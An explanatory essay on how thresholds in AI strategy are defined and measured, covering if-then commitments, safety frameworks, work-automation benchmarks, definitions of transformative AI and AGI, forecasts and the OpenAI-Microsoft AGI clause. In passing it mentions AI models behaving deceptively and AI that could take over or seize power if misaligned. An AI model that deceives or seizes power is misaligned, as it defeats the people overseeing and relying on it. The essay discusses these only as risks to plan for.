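# How thresholds in AI strategy are measured, and why many never are

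## What does it take to turn a threshold into a measurement?

Plans for advanced AI often contain a threshold: a level of some quantity or ability at which something is supposed to change. A company may promise tighter security once a model can help a novice build a weapon. A government may want to act once AI does a certain share of paid work. Writers on long-term strategy often tie their advice to the arrival of transformative AI, which roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Before anyone can measure whether AI has reached one of these levels, somebody has to choose what to observe and how much of it is enough.

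### Agreeing in advance

People who work on AI risk disagree about when dangerous abilities will appear, and some doubt they ever will. Thresholds offer them a way to plan despite this disagreement. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives the basic form: if an AI model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who expects it in fifty years can both agree to such a commitment, because the first expects it to bring safeguards soon and the second expects to pay for little more than some testing.

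The primer's author helped develop if-then commitments in 2023 and advocates them, but concedes that they are better suited to sudden, preventable catastrophes than to harms that build up through many small incidents. The author also concedes that voluntary promises are unlikely to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long.

Writing the trigger down early also means nobody can quietly move it later. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that someone drafting a commitment in 2020 might have named deceptive behaviour by an AI as grounds for a pause, and that models have since behaved that way. But because no such commitment was written down, nobody can now check how strict the wording would have been, or whether a laboratory demonstration would have counted.

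Most existing if-then commitments are in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the capability levels High and Critical. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve such policies, nine with capability thresholds and eight with conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for risk tiers that "are measurable". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no standardised external audits, so outsiders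 have little means of checking compliance.

### From concept to action

Social scientists have spent decades measuring abstract and disputed things such as democracy and ideology. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) propose using the same method for AI. The first step is to narrow a concept, which is usually a loose bundle of meanings, to an explicit definition. The next is to choose indicators, the observable variables that reflect the concept, and the last is to build an instrument for measuring them, such as a set of tasks with marking rules. They think AI researchers often go straight from the loose concept to the test, which makes it hard to know what the test measures.

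Conversely, a threshold can have an exact definition but no method for measuring it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Anthropic with a quite precise, quantitative definition of its higher threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, but marks the company down for not indicating how it would measure that acceleration.

Something is supposed to happen when AI crosses a threshold, so a measurement alone is not enough. The full sequence is a concept, a definition, an indicator, a cut-off, a rule for uncertain results, a judge and an action. Operationalization is the set of rules that turn the concept into observations, so that different people would reach the same verdict.

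Suppose a firm adopts the threshold "AI can replace a junior analyst" and asks two managers to work out the details separately. One runs the technology budget and the other heads the analysts' desk.

| Step | Budget manager | Desk head |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | AI can replace a junior analyst | AI can replace a junior analyst |
| Definition | AI does most of the tasks in an analyst's week acceptably | The desk could leave the post empty for a year and lose nothing |
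| Indicator | Average mark on a sample of real tasks | Share of finished work that the desk can use without redoing it |
| Cut-off | 50% | 95% |
| Uncertain results | Too close to call counts as crossed | Too close to call counts as not crossed |
| Judge | The technology team | The senior staff who sign off the work |
| Action | Buy licences and retrain the analysts | Stop hiring graduates |

The desk head and the budget manager are both being reasonable. A firm that mistakenly stops hiring graduates will be short of experienced staff some years later, so the desk head has reason to be strict, while the budget manager risks only some licence fees.

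Results from late 2026 would let both of them claim to be right. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models the regular work of their research group, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they expect of human work. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, which clears the budget manager's bar. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the successors of those two, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The two newest led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, so anyone judging by general ability would have picked them as the most likely to pass.

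The managers' quarrel is about the definition, and a better test would not end it. People who share a definition can still fall out over the instrument. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three tests of professional work as they stood that February:

- GDPval, from OpenAI, has tasks from 44 occupations that take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts rated the best model's work as good as a human's or better 74% of the time.
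- APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, imitates the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, in folders cluttered with irrelevant files. The tasks take about two hours and the top score was 30%.
- The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, mostly visual, which took people 29 hours on average. The top score was 4%.

AI had passed a 50% cut-off on GDPval but was far below it on the other benchmarks. APEX-Agents comes closest to the analyst's job, though it also covers two other professions. Whether AI passes can also depend on the marking rules. GDPval's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties, so AI would pass a two-thirds cut-off only if ties count. The date matters too, since the best result on the Remote Labor Index had reached 16.1% by July, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported.

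Measuring a threshold also requires deciding whom to compare the AI with. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises frameworks that compare a new model with earlier AI systems rather than with people who have no AI, because each small increase in danger can then look like normal progress. Many frameworks also leave open whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. Both choices affect any estimate of uplift, which is how much better or faster people perform a task with AI than without it. The analyst threshold similarly leaves open whether the analyst uses AI. If the AI must beat an analyst who also uses AI all day, the threshold becomes harder to reach with every new model.

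### Proxies and early signs

Each of these test scores is a proxy. It measures performance on tasks as a stand-in for performance in a job, which is what the firm cares about. Brand and Burnham point out that in all three tests the model gets one set of instructions and produces one result, without the questions and corrections of ordinary work. They would take high scores as a sign that people will delegate more, not that whole professions have become automatic.

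Jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives the example of podcast interviews. If AI learns to write better questions in advance, staff spend their time understanding those questions and asking good follow-ups during the recording. Similarly, an analyst's job may be rather different by the time AI can do every task on a list drawn up today.

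Planners mostly want leading indicators, which move before the event of interest. Lagging indicators, such as graduate hiring or analysts' pay, are closer to what the firm cares about, but they move only after the event, too late to prepare for it. Epoch AI thought GDPval was the best candidate among benchmarks for a leading indicator of job automation. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after the benchmark's release, but the economic effects of AI remained muted. Firms may be slow to adopt AI, with the effects still to come, or the test may omit what makes the jobs hard. Planners need the lagging data to tell which, so they have to wait anyway. Wallach and colleagues would call this a question of predictive validity, which is whether a measurement predicts related events outside the test.

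A proxy can also saturate, which means that models score so high on the test that their results no longer distinguish them. After that, further gains in ability don't show up in the scores.

### Showing that a model has not got there

When testing for dangerous capabilities, a developer would most like to show that a model has not reached a threshold. This is called ruling out, and it is a separate task from showing that the model has reached it. Suppose a test has 480 tasks, the cut-off is 50% and a model scores 52%. If the tasks are independent samples of the work, the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 480), or about 2.3 percentage points, and the 95% range runs from roughly 47.5% to 56.5%. Because that range includes the cut-off, the tester has neither shown that the model is over the threshold nor ruled it out. The result counts as a pass under the budget manager's rule for uncertain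 results and a fail under the desk head's.

A low score is weaker evidence of inability than it looks, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or too little time. This is often a bigger problem than sampling error. Brand and Burnham report that in the first runs of the Remote Labor Index, models had one hour for projects that had taken people days.

The Carnegie Endowment primer gives an example threshold for weapons, which is an AI that gives a malicious person a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The ideal experiment would set such people to work, some with the model and some without, and count the successes. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers could set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless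 substitute, which is slow and expensive. A human expert could instead play the AI in a chat with novices to find out where they most need help, and the transcripts could supply questions for a quicker test. The cheapest method, and the most common when the primer appeared, is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

Answering a test's questions is easier than guiding a novice through a weapons project, so a model that answers badly is unlikely to be much of a guide, while one that answers well may or may not be. Anthropic (2026) described this problem when explaining a revision of its RSP. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same tests could not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and studies of this kind take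 so long that stronger models are out before they finish.

Developers have mostly dealt with this by acting early. Some leave a buffer, so that safeguards apply when tests suggest that a threshold is near. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. Acting early settles what the company itself should do, but it does less to persuade anyone else. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

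### Where to draw the line

The analyst threshold concerns a capability, but a planner could base a threshold on something else. Governments are also considering which thresholds to use, though in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) thought it was still unclear which would be appropriate. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares four kinds of threshold.

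Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is an input that developers can count fairly easily. It tracks ability only loosely, because better algorithms produce capable models from less compute, and the Forum would use it at most as a first filter. Capability thresholds, the most common kind in safety frameworks, are more informative about possible harm and still practical to test, but they don't account for who will use the model or what protections surround it.

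Outcome thresholds are defined by events in the world. For the analyst, one might be that firms employ half as many juniors as before. Such a figure is a lagging indicator because it shows a change only after it has happened. That delay may be tolerable for employment, but it clearly isn't for a pandemic. Meta's framework therefore specifies catastrophic outcomes in advance, and assessors judge whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause them.

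Risk thresholds limit the probability of a given harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, offer a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate. An OECD article, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cites a working example from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Aviation regulators can use such a number because they have long records and understand well how aircraft fail. The Forum acknowledges that the historical data do not exist for frontier AI.

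## Has anyone said how we would know that transformative AI had arrived?

Several people have, but most of their definitions would let us tell only while the change was under way or after it. Transformative AI is usually defined by its effects on the world, which makes it an outcome threshold, while the better-known term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually refers to what a system can do. Neither term has one agreed meaning. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and recommends asking what a definition is for instead of looking for the best one. Definitions of transformative AI are loose because the people who wrote them mostly wanted to decide, years ahead, what to fund and work on, and did not need to know the day it arrived.

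### Definitions of transformative AI

The best-known definition comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which explained the concerns of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker about to make AI risk a major priority. He called AI transformative if it brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Judging whether a transition is that significant takes a long time. Britain's industrial revolution ran from the middle of the eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth, so someone applying the test in 1780 would have had to guess how the next seventy years would go.

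Karnofsky conceded that this left a lot of room for judgement and added a more detailed version. AI counts as transformative if it meets any one of these descriptions:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, unaided and for about what it costs to employ people.
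- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built on AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

An observer could apply the jobs-based description in advance because it concerns what AI could do, whether or not employers have adopted it. Its fixed date of 2016 keeps the standard constant as jobs change. The other two descriptions depend on what turns out to have driven a historic transition, which nobody can confirm until late in the process.

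Even the jobs description has no list of tasks and no one to check them. Its wage and job criteria can also give different results. Office workers in rich countries earn a large share of the world's wages, while a large share of its jobs are manual, so AI that could do nearly all office work might meet the wage criterion well before the job criterion. Karnofsky called the detailed version "far from precise" and meant it to help people imagine how they would judge for themselves. He also used it to forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, a period that ends in May 2036.

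Five years later, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky described AI that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, either as a single system or as a collection of systems. He thought this kind of AI could be transformative and named it PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. He reasoned that the supply of human minds limits innovation, and the human population grows slowly. AI that could do all the work of innovation could also copy itself and find cheaper ways to make more copies, which would then have more ideas.

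Observers could tell early whether this definition had been met, because they would look at laboratories and not at the whole economy. The test would be whether research continues at full speed when people stop contributing. But the definition requires AI to do "all" of the research, so if one step still needed a person, the threshold would not be crossed, even if research were moving many times faster than before. Developers have made more effort to test for a narrower milestone, AI that does AI research.

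Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four existing definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. They thought people were using one word for changes of very different sizes, and proposed three levels. Every level requires practically irreversible change, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources it has.

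Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI, the middle level, affects most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and a key indicator is a pervasive rise in economic productivity. Radically transformative AI changes the measures of human progress and well-being as drastically as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. With these levels, two people can tell whether they disagree about AI or only about the word "transformative". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought wider use of existing surveillance technology could plausibly reach the narrow level, which is very different from what Karnofsky meant by transformative AI.

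All three levels refer to AI with the *potential* for such change, since nobody can be certain in advance what a technology will lead to. This wording lets people judge that AI has reached a level before the change occurs, but that judgment is a forecast. Higher productivity would be firmer evidence, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that a general-purpose technology often raises productivity only after much improvement and many complementary inventions.

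Some forecasters define transformative AI by economic growth, for example as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast. At 3% a year the economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% in less than three. Statistical offices already collect the figures, so different people would agree about the growth, though perhaps not about whether AI had caused it. One fast year could be a recovery from a recession, so a careful observer would want at least two, and after two years at 30% the economy would be 69% larger. Growth figures also wouldn't show the harms that many planners care about most, such as an AI system gaining the ability to seize power.

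AGI looks easier to judge early because most definitions of it concern ability. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI running from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" and placed ChatGPT at the lowest. But as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* pointed out, they did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks a system must perform to count as general, or how to determine the human level for comparison.

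*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) contrasts DeepMind's levels with two alternatives. A group of 33 authors compares AI with the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult, while François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Aguilera Briones considers these to be three different quantities.

Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition applied, only those based on task performance supported the claim. Under those based on economic value, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so others might score them differently, but the exercise shows that the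 same evidence can support opposite verdicts.

### How far wording moves forecasts

A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts showed how much the choice of words can matter. It asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals to forecast AI progress. Some estimated when the world would have "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when it would have "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern what is feasible, not what employers have adopted.

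Aguilera Briones reports a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. The two dates ought to be close together, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and if machines can do every task better than people, they should be able to do every occupation too.

The wording of the definitions may not explain the whole gap between the dates. The researchers who estimated full automation first answered questions about particular occupations, which may have made them think of hard cases. Only the question on machine intelligence included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Neither difference concerns AI itself, and a planner who saw just one of the dates could not tell how much it depended on the way AI Impacts asked the question.

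Actual news about AI changed the answers much less. AI Impacts had also asked about high-level machine intelligence in 2022, and according to the philosopher Toby Ord in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the expected wait fell by about 30% over the following year. That is a large shift for one year, but it amounts to roughly a decade.

Later forecasts are hard to compare with these dates because most forecasters choose their own event. Ord collected several forecasts early in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord's own median was 2038, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.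 We can't tell from these figures alone how much of the difference comes from disagreement about AI and how much from dating different events.

In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra all estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, and because the question was worded the same way for all three, the gap reflected a disagreement about AI. Ord could also see that their ranges overlapped a good deal, and that Kokotajlo's had since moved later and Erdil's earlier. Without a fixed question, he could not have told whether their views were converging or they had started forecasting different things.

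### One forecasting question in detail

Forecasting sites need questions that somebody can eventually settle. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* has been open since January 2020 and has drawn about 1,900 forecasters. It replaces the general idea of AGI with a set of tests, and Manifold, a prediction market, runs a copy with the same criteria. One unified system has to pass all of them, and each has to be something that at least some humans can do:

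- The system reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which it exchanges text, images and audio with judges, who ask difficult questions to unmask it.
- It answers at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of a large set of exam questions, and 90% on average.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of programming problems at the level of a job interview, at the first attempt.
- Given a suitable robotic body and instructions written for people, it assembles a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car.

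The system must be "unified" rather than a bundle of specialised programs, so it should be able to explain its exam answers, for instance, or report on its progress with the car. A public demonstration would settle the question, as would a credible statement from the developers that their system can do all this.

In late October 2025, the forecast for the question Anthony (2020) wrote was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. By late 2026 the question was still open, and the Metaculus forecast was 15 April 2030, more than three years earlier.

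That date may depend largely on when an AI can assemble the model car. Leading models have largely saturated tests like the exam questions and programming problems, which leaves the Turing test and the robotics. An AI that designed new medicines and ran most of the world's offices would not qualify if it could not assemble the car. A system could also pass every test and change little. A Manifold user opened a market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, on whether the first system to meet the criteria would fall short of what that user would call AGI. The market stood at 76%, but so few people had traded that this shows only that some forecasters share the worry.

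### When a definition carries money

OpenAI and Microsoft had a strong reason to settle what AGI means, because under their 2019 contract Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI once OpenAI reached it. The contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported the contract's wording after the document became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

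That definition does not specify which work counts, how much of it is "most", or whether the system has to do the work in practice or only in tests, so it matters a great deal who decides. OpenAI's published rules, quoted in Fortune (2024), left the decision to its own board. The board was responsible for OpenAI's mission, but it also represented one party to the licence, and a finding that the definition had been met would have cut off the other party's rights.

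The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test, under which the systems also had to be capable of generating the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold could be many years away.

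The new test set a figure of $100 billion in profits, but somebody would still have had to estimate whether a system met it. According to TechCrunch's summary, quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the systems needed "the ability to generate" the profits, so OpenAI would not have had to earn them first. The figure came from what the investors were entitled to, not from a study of human work. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion for the return on its early investments, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial. A $100 billion condition would have protected a return of that size quite well. Profits also might not have reflected how broadly capable a system was, since a narrow product could sell in enormous numbers and OpenAI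 could give a broadly capable system away.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 regardless of the panel's decision, and would include models developed after AGI.

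An outside panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still needs a definition to apply, and someone has to appoint it. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an article in The Verge, asked who would choose the experts. The Decoder recalled that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had described claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

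In February 2026 the contractual definition and the process for applying it were still in place, according to a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later the companies amended the agreement. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI's revenue payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. OpenAI had never declared AGI under the clause, which Willison concluded no longer applied.

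The payments now depend on a date and an amount of money, which both companies can check without experts. OpenAI gave simplicity and predictability as reasons for the amendment. The amendment also changed licences and cloud arrangements, so it doesn't prove the definition was unworkable. Still, the two companies had more access to the technology than anyone else and a large financial interest in whether the definition was met. Over seven years they changed the test, then changed who would judge it, and finally stopped relying on either for the payments.

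### Can a vague concept be the right one to forecast?

Ord thinks people are too quick to dismiss terms like AGI for being vague. In *Broad Timelines* he compares forecasters to hikers who see a mountain rising into the clouds. As they climb, the mist thickens gradually, and they cannot agree on when they enter the cloud, though later they all agree that they are above it. The idea of being in the cloud was still useful, because it led them to bring ropes for the stretch with poor visibility.

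Ord is interested in the point at which AI causes civilisation-scale changes. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this point because many plans need to pay off before it, and plans that would pay off later are likely to be seriously disrupted.

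Ord has also explained why he does not swap this for something checkable, such as the date when AI can replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Forecasters would then have to consider whether 1% of those jobs will always go to people, for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships. That could delay the date by decades without changing how long humanity has to make AI safe. A forecaster who got the date right would still need to work out how it relates to that deadline.

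The Metaculus question supports his point, since assembling the model Ferrari has about as little to do with the deadline as automating the last 1% of remote jobs. The 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey may be another example, if researchers who considered every occupation focused on the few that seemed hardest to automate.

His example, however, is mainly an argument against extreme cut-offs. With a cut-off of 90%, the jobs that society reserves for people would matter much less, and the definition would be just as easy to check. His point about the remaining step, from the checkable event to the deadline, is harder to answer. But a forecaster who dates the vague event directly must take the same step without showing it. Giving separate dates for the 90% mark and the deadline lets critics see which one they disagree with.

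The meaning of a vague threshold can also shift unnoticed within a single piece of writing. Ord introduces his threshold with examples joined by "or", so meeting any one of them is enough. But his own forecast is for AI that could take over the world *and* is doubling the rate of progress. Requiring both can make the date later but not earlier. If AI doubled the rate of progress in 2032 but could not take over until 2040, transformative AI would arrive in 2032 by the definition in his introduction and in 2040 by the one in his forecast.

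For Ord's purposes, an eight-year difference may not matter much. His 80% range for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, so most of his uncertainty does not come from definitions. He discusses, for example, whether to write a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about one in five, and concludes that a book can still be worth writing. A slightly different threshold would hardly change that conclusion.

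Some decisions depend on knowing at the time whether a threshold has been crossed. Ord accepts that his concepts become much less useful near the boundary, and he thinks AI is already near the boundary for AGI. An article in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that the leading AI systems should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher but agrees that the matter is debatable. A company that had promised to tighten its security at AGI would now struggle to tell whether the promise applied, and it would have commercial reasons to decide that it did not yet apply.

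Critics of the term "transformative AI" add that a forecast is of limited use if nobody can say what would make it wrong. They argue that someone could already credit advanced software with a transition as large as the industrial revolution. If people still disagree in 2036 about whether AI has been transformative, for example, they won't be able to score Karnofsky's forecast for that year or learn from it whose judgement to trust.

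Exact thresholds go wrong too, but their errors are easier to see. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it initially defined as those capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* cites this as an example of a legal definition drifting away from its purpose, since ordinary computers kept getting faster and officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. Officials knew to change the threshold because anyone could compare it with the computers on sale and see that it was out of date.

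## What do claims that AI has automated a percentage of work measure?

Such claims measure different things, depending on what the percentage is a share of and what the speaker means by "automated". Thresholds of this kind are popular because they look easy to check. Convergence Analysis, a research group, noted that surveys often ask when AI will be as good as people at some share of tasks, usually between 80% and 100%. The group suggested that AI could transform society once it "automates a large fraction of current tasks". It also took Google DeepMind's "Competent" level of AGI, which means outperforming at least 50% of skilled adults, to imply a good deal of task automation. But that 50% is a share of people, so AI could translate better than half of all translators without doing half of all translation work.

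### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a law office employs eight clerks at $40,000 a year and two lawyers at $160,000, all working the same hours. AI can do half of each clerk's work and none of the lawyers'. It can therefore do 40% of the office's work measured by hours, but 25% measured by wages, because the two lawyers earn half the payroll. If the office manager lists 40 distinct tasks, 30 for lawyers and 10 for clerks, and AI can do six of the clerks' tasks, the figure is 15%. The share of whole jobs AI can do is zero, because every clerk still has half their work to do.

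All of these figures concern what AI could do. The clerks might actually use it for only a quarter of their time, which is 20% of the office's hours. If they then spend the time they save on a backlog of filing, nobody works less and the payroll stays the same. People call work "automated" when AI could do it, when workers use AI for it, or when workers have stopped doing it.

The denominator also changes over time. Most American workers in 1800 farmed, and hardly any do now, so if work is weighted by the jobs people had in 1800, machines have automated most of it. People moved to jobs that those weights don't include. Similarly, if AI takes over 30 of an office's 100 weekly hours and the staff find 30 hours of new work that AI can't do, AI has automated 30% of the old work and 23% of the new total, while the staff work as many hours as before.

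### From 20% to 100%

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson used percentages of this kind in a well-known forecast of how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate 100%. His median was three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

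Davidson defined a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, such as looking at a leak and working out its cause when the job is plumbing. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run a copy of the AI for everyone now doing the task. The percentage therefore measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

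Once machines do a task cheaply, people usually spend a smaller share of their money on it. With up-to-date weights, the tasks that AI had taken over would count for less and less, and the automated share could fall while AI was improving. Fixing the weights at 2020 values avoids this problem but leaves out any task invented since then. Davidson acknowledged this omission, and also that the share would be hard to measure in practice.

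Davidson converted the percentages into years using effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. His best guess was that AI at the 100% mark would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI at the 20% mark, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. If effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. A fuller model, in which AI takes over part of AI research and so speeds up the rest, reduced this to five years. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, and the median was about three years.

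The eight-year estimate counts from when AI reaches 20%, a starting point Davidson called "fairly arbitrary". He thought one lucky success, such as self-driving cars, could take AI to 5%, while at 50% the world might already be transformed. If AI at 50% needs ten times the effective compute of AI at 20%, counting from 50% would cut the estimate to six years without any change in AI itself. If the requirements for 100% stay fixed, a wider gap between 20% and 100% also makes full automation arrive sooner, because AI reaches 20% and starts helping with research earlier.

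Davidson's model also assumed that investors would "wake up" to AI's potential, and spend much more on it, when it could automate about 6% of tasks. He excluded simulations in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. That exclusion alone reduced the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold, so his estimate of the current share helped to determine the forecast. He based that estimate on valuations of the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion, though he was not sure they were reliable. He estimated that AI would have to add about $500 billion a year to the economy to have automated 1% of cognitive tasks.

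Nobody seems to estimate Davidson's percentage regularly. When a listener asked publicly whether anyone was tracking it, someone pointed them to Epoch AI's online version of the model. At its default settings, that version put the share at almost zero and projected that it would reach 1% around 2029. But that date is an output of the model, so it would stay the same however much actual offices changed.

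Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a widely read summary, also changes what the percentage measures. It describes the starting point as AI that can do 20% of all human *jobs*, weighted by economic value. In the law office, AI can do 25% of the work by wages but no whole job, so the office has passed the 20% mark under Davidson's wording but is at 0% under the summary's.

### How much faster does the work get?

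Suppose AI makes a fraction *f* of someone's work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The work now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of the time it used to, so the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If a researcher spends 30% of their hours coding and AI makes 90% of that coding instantaneous, then *f* is 0.27, *f*/*s* is zero, and output rises by a factor of 1/0.73, or about 1.37. If AI instead makes that part ten times as fast, the factor is 1.32. Even if all the coding became instantaneous, the factor would be only 1.43, because the researcher still has to read, plan experiments, wait for results and talk to colleagues. To double the researcher's output, AI would have to eliminate half of all their working hours.

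Davidson uses the same rule to estimate the minimum effect of automation on the economy. If AI automates half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and output doubles. If it automates three-quarters, output quadruples. He thinks the effect could be larger, because AI systems would soon do far more of the automated tasks than people ever did. Based on his best guess about how much the remaining human tasks would limit output, automating half of all tasks would raise output eightfold at most.

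New tasks reduce the speed-up. If the researcher spends the equivalent of 10% of the old working week checking the AI's code, the factor falls from 1.37 to 1/0.83, or 1.20. Brand and Burnham expect checking to take up more of people's time as they delegate more.

The formula also assumes that researchers use the time saved to do more of every task in the same proportions as before, which people rarely do. When coding takes less time, a researcher may choose projects that need a lot of code and gain more from the AI than the formula predicts, or write programs that weren't worth the effort before and gain less.

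### Measures that come closest

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closest to directly testing whether AI could replace people on whole pieces of paid work. For the index, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers, most of them on Upwork, along with the client's instructions and files. An AI agent receives the same instructions and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would have accepted the AI's work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

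Even here, the percentage depends on how projects are weighted. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects accounted for only 1.2% of the freelancers' earnings ($1,720 of about $144,000). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of projects, but Sonnet's were worth about 50% more than Grok's. Weighting by hours would give another figure. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports later results, models are no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer.

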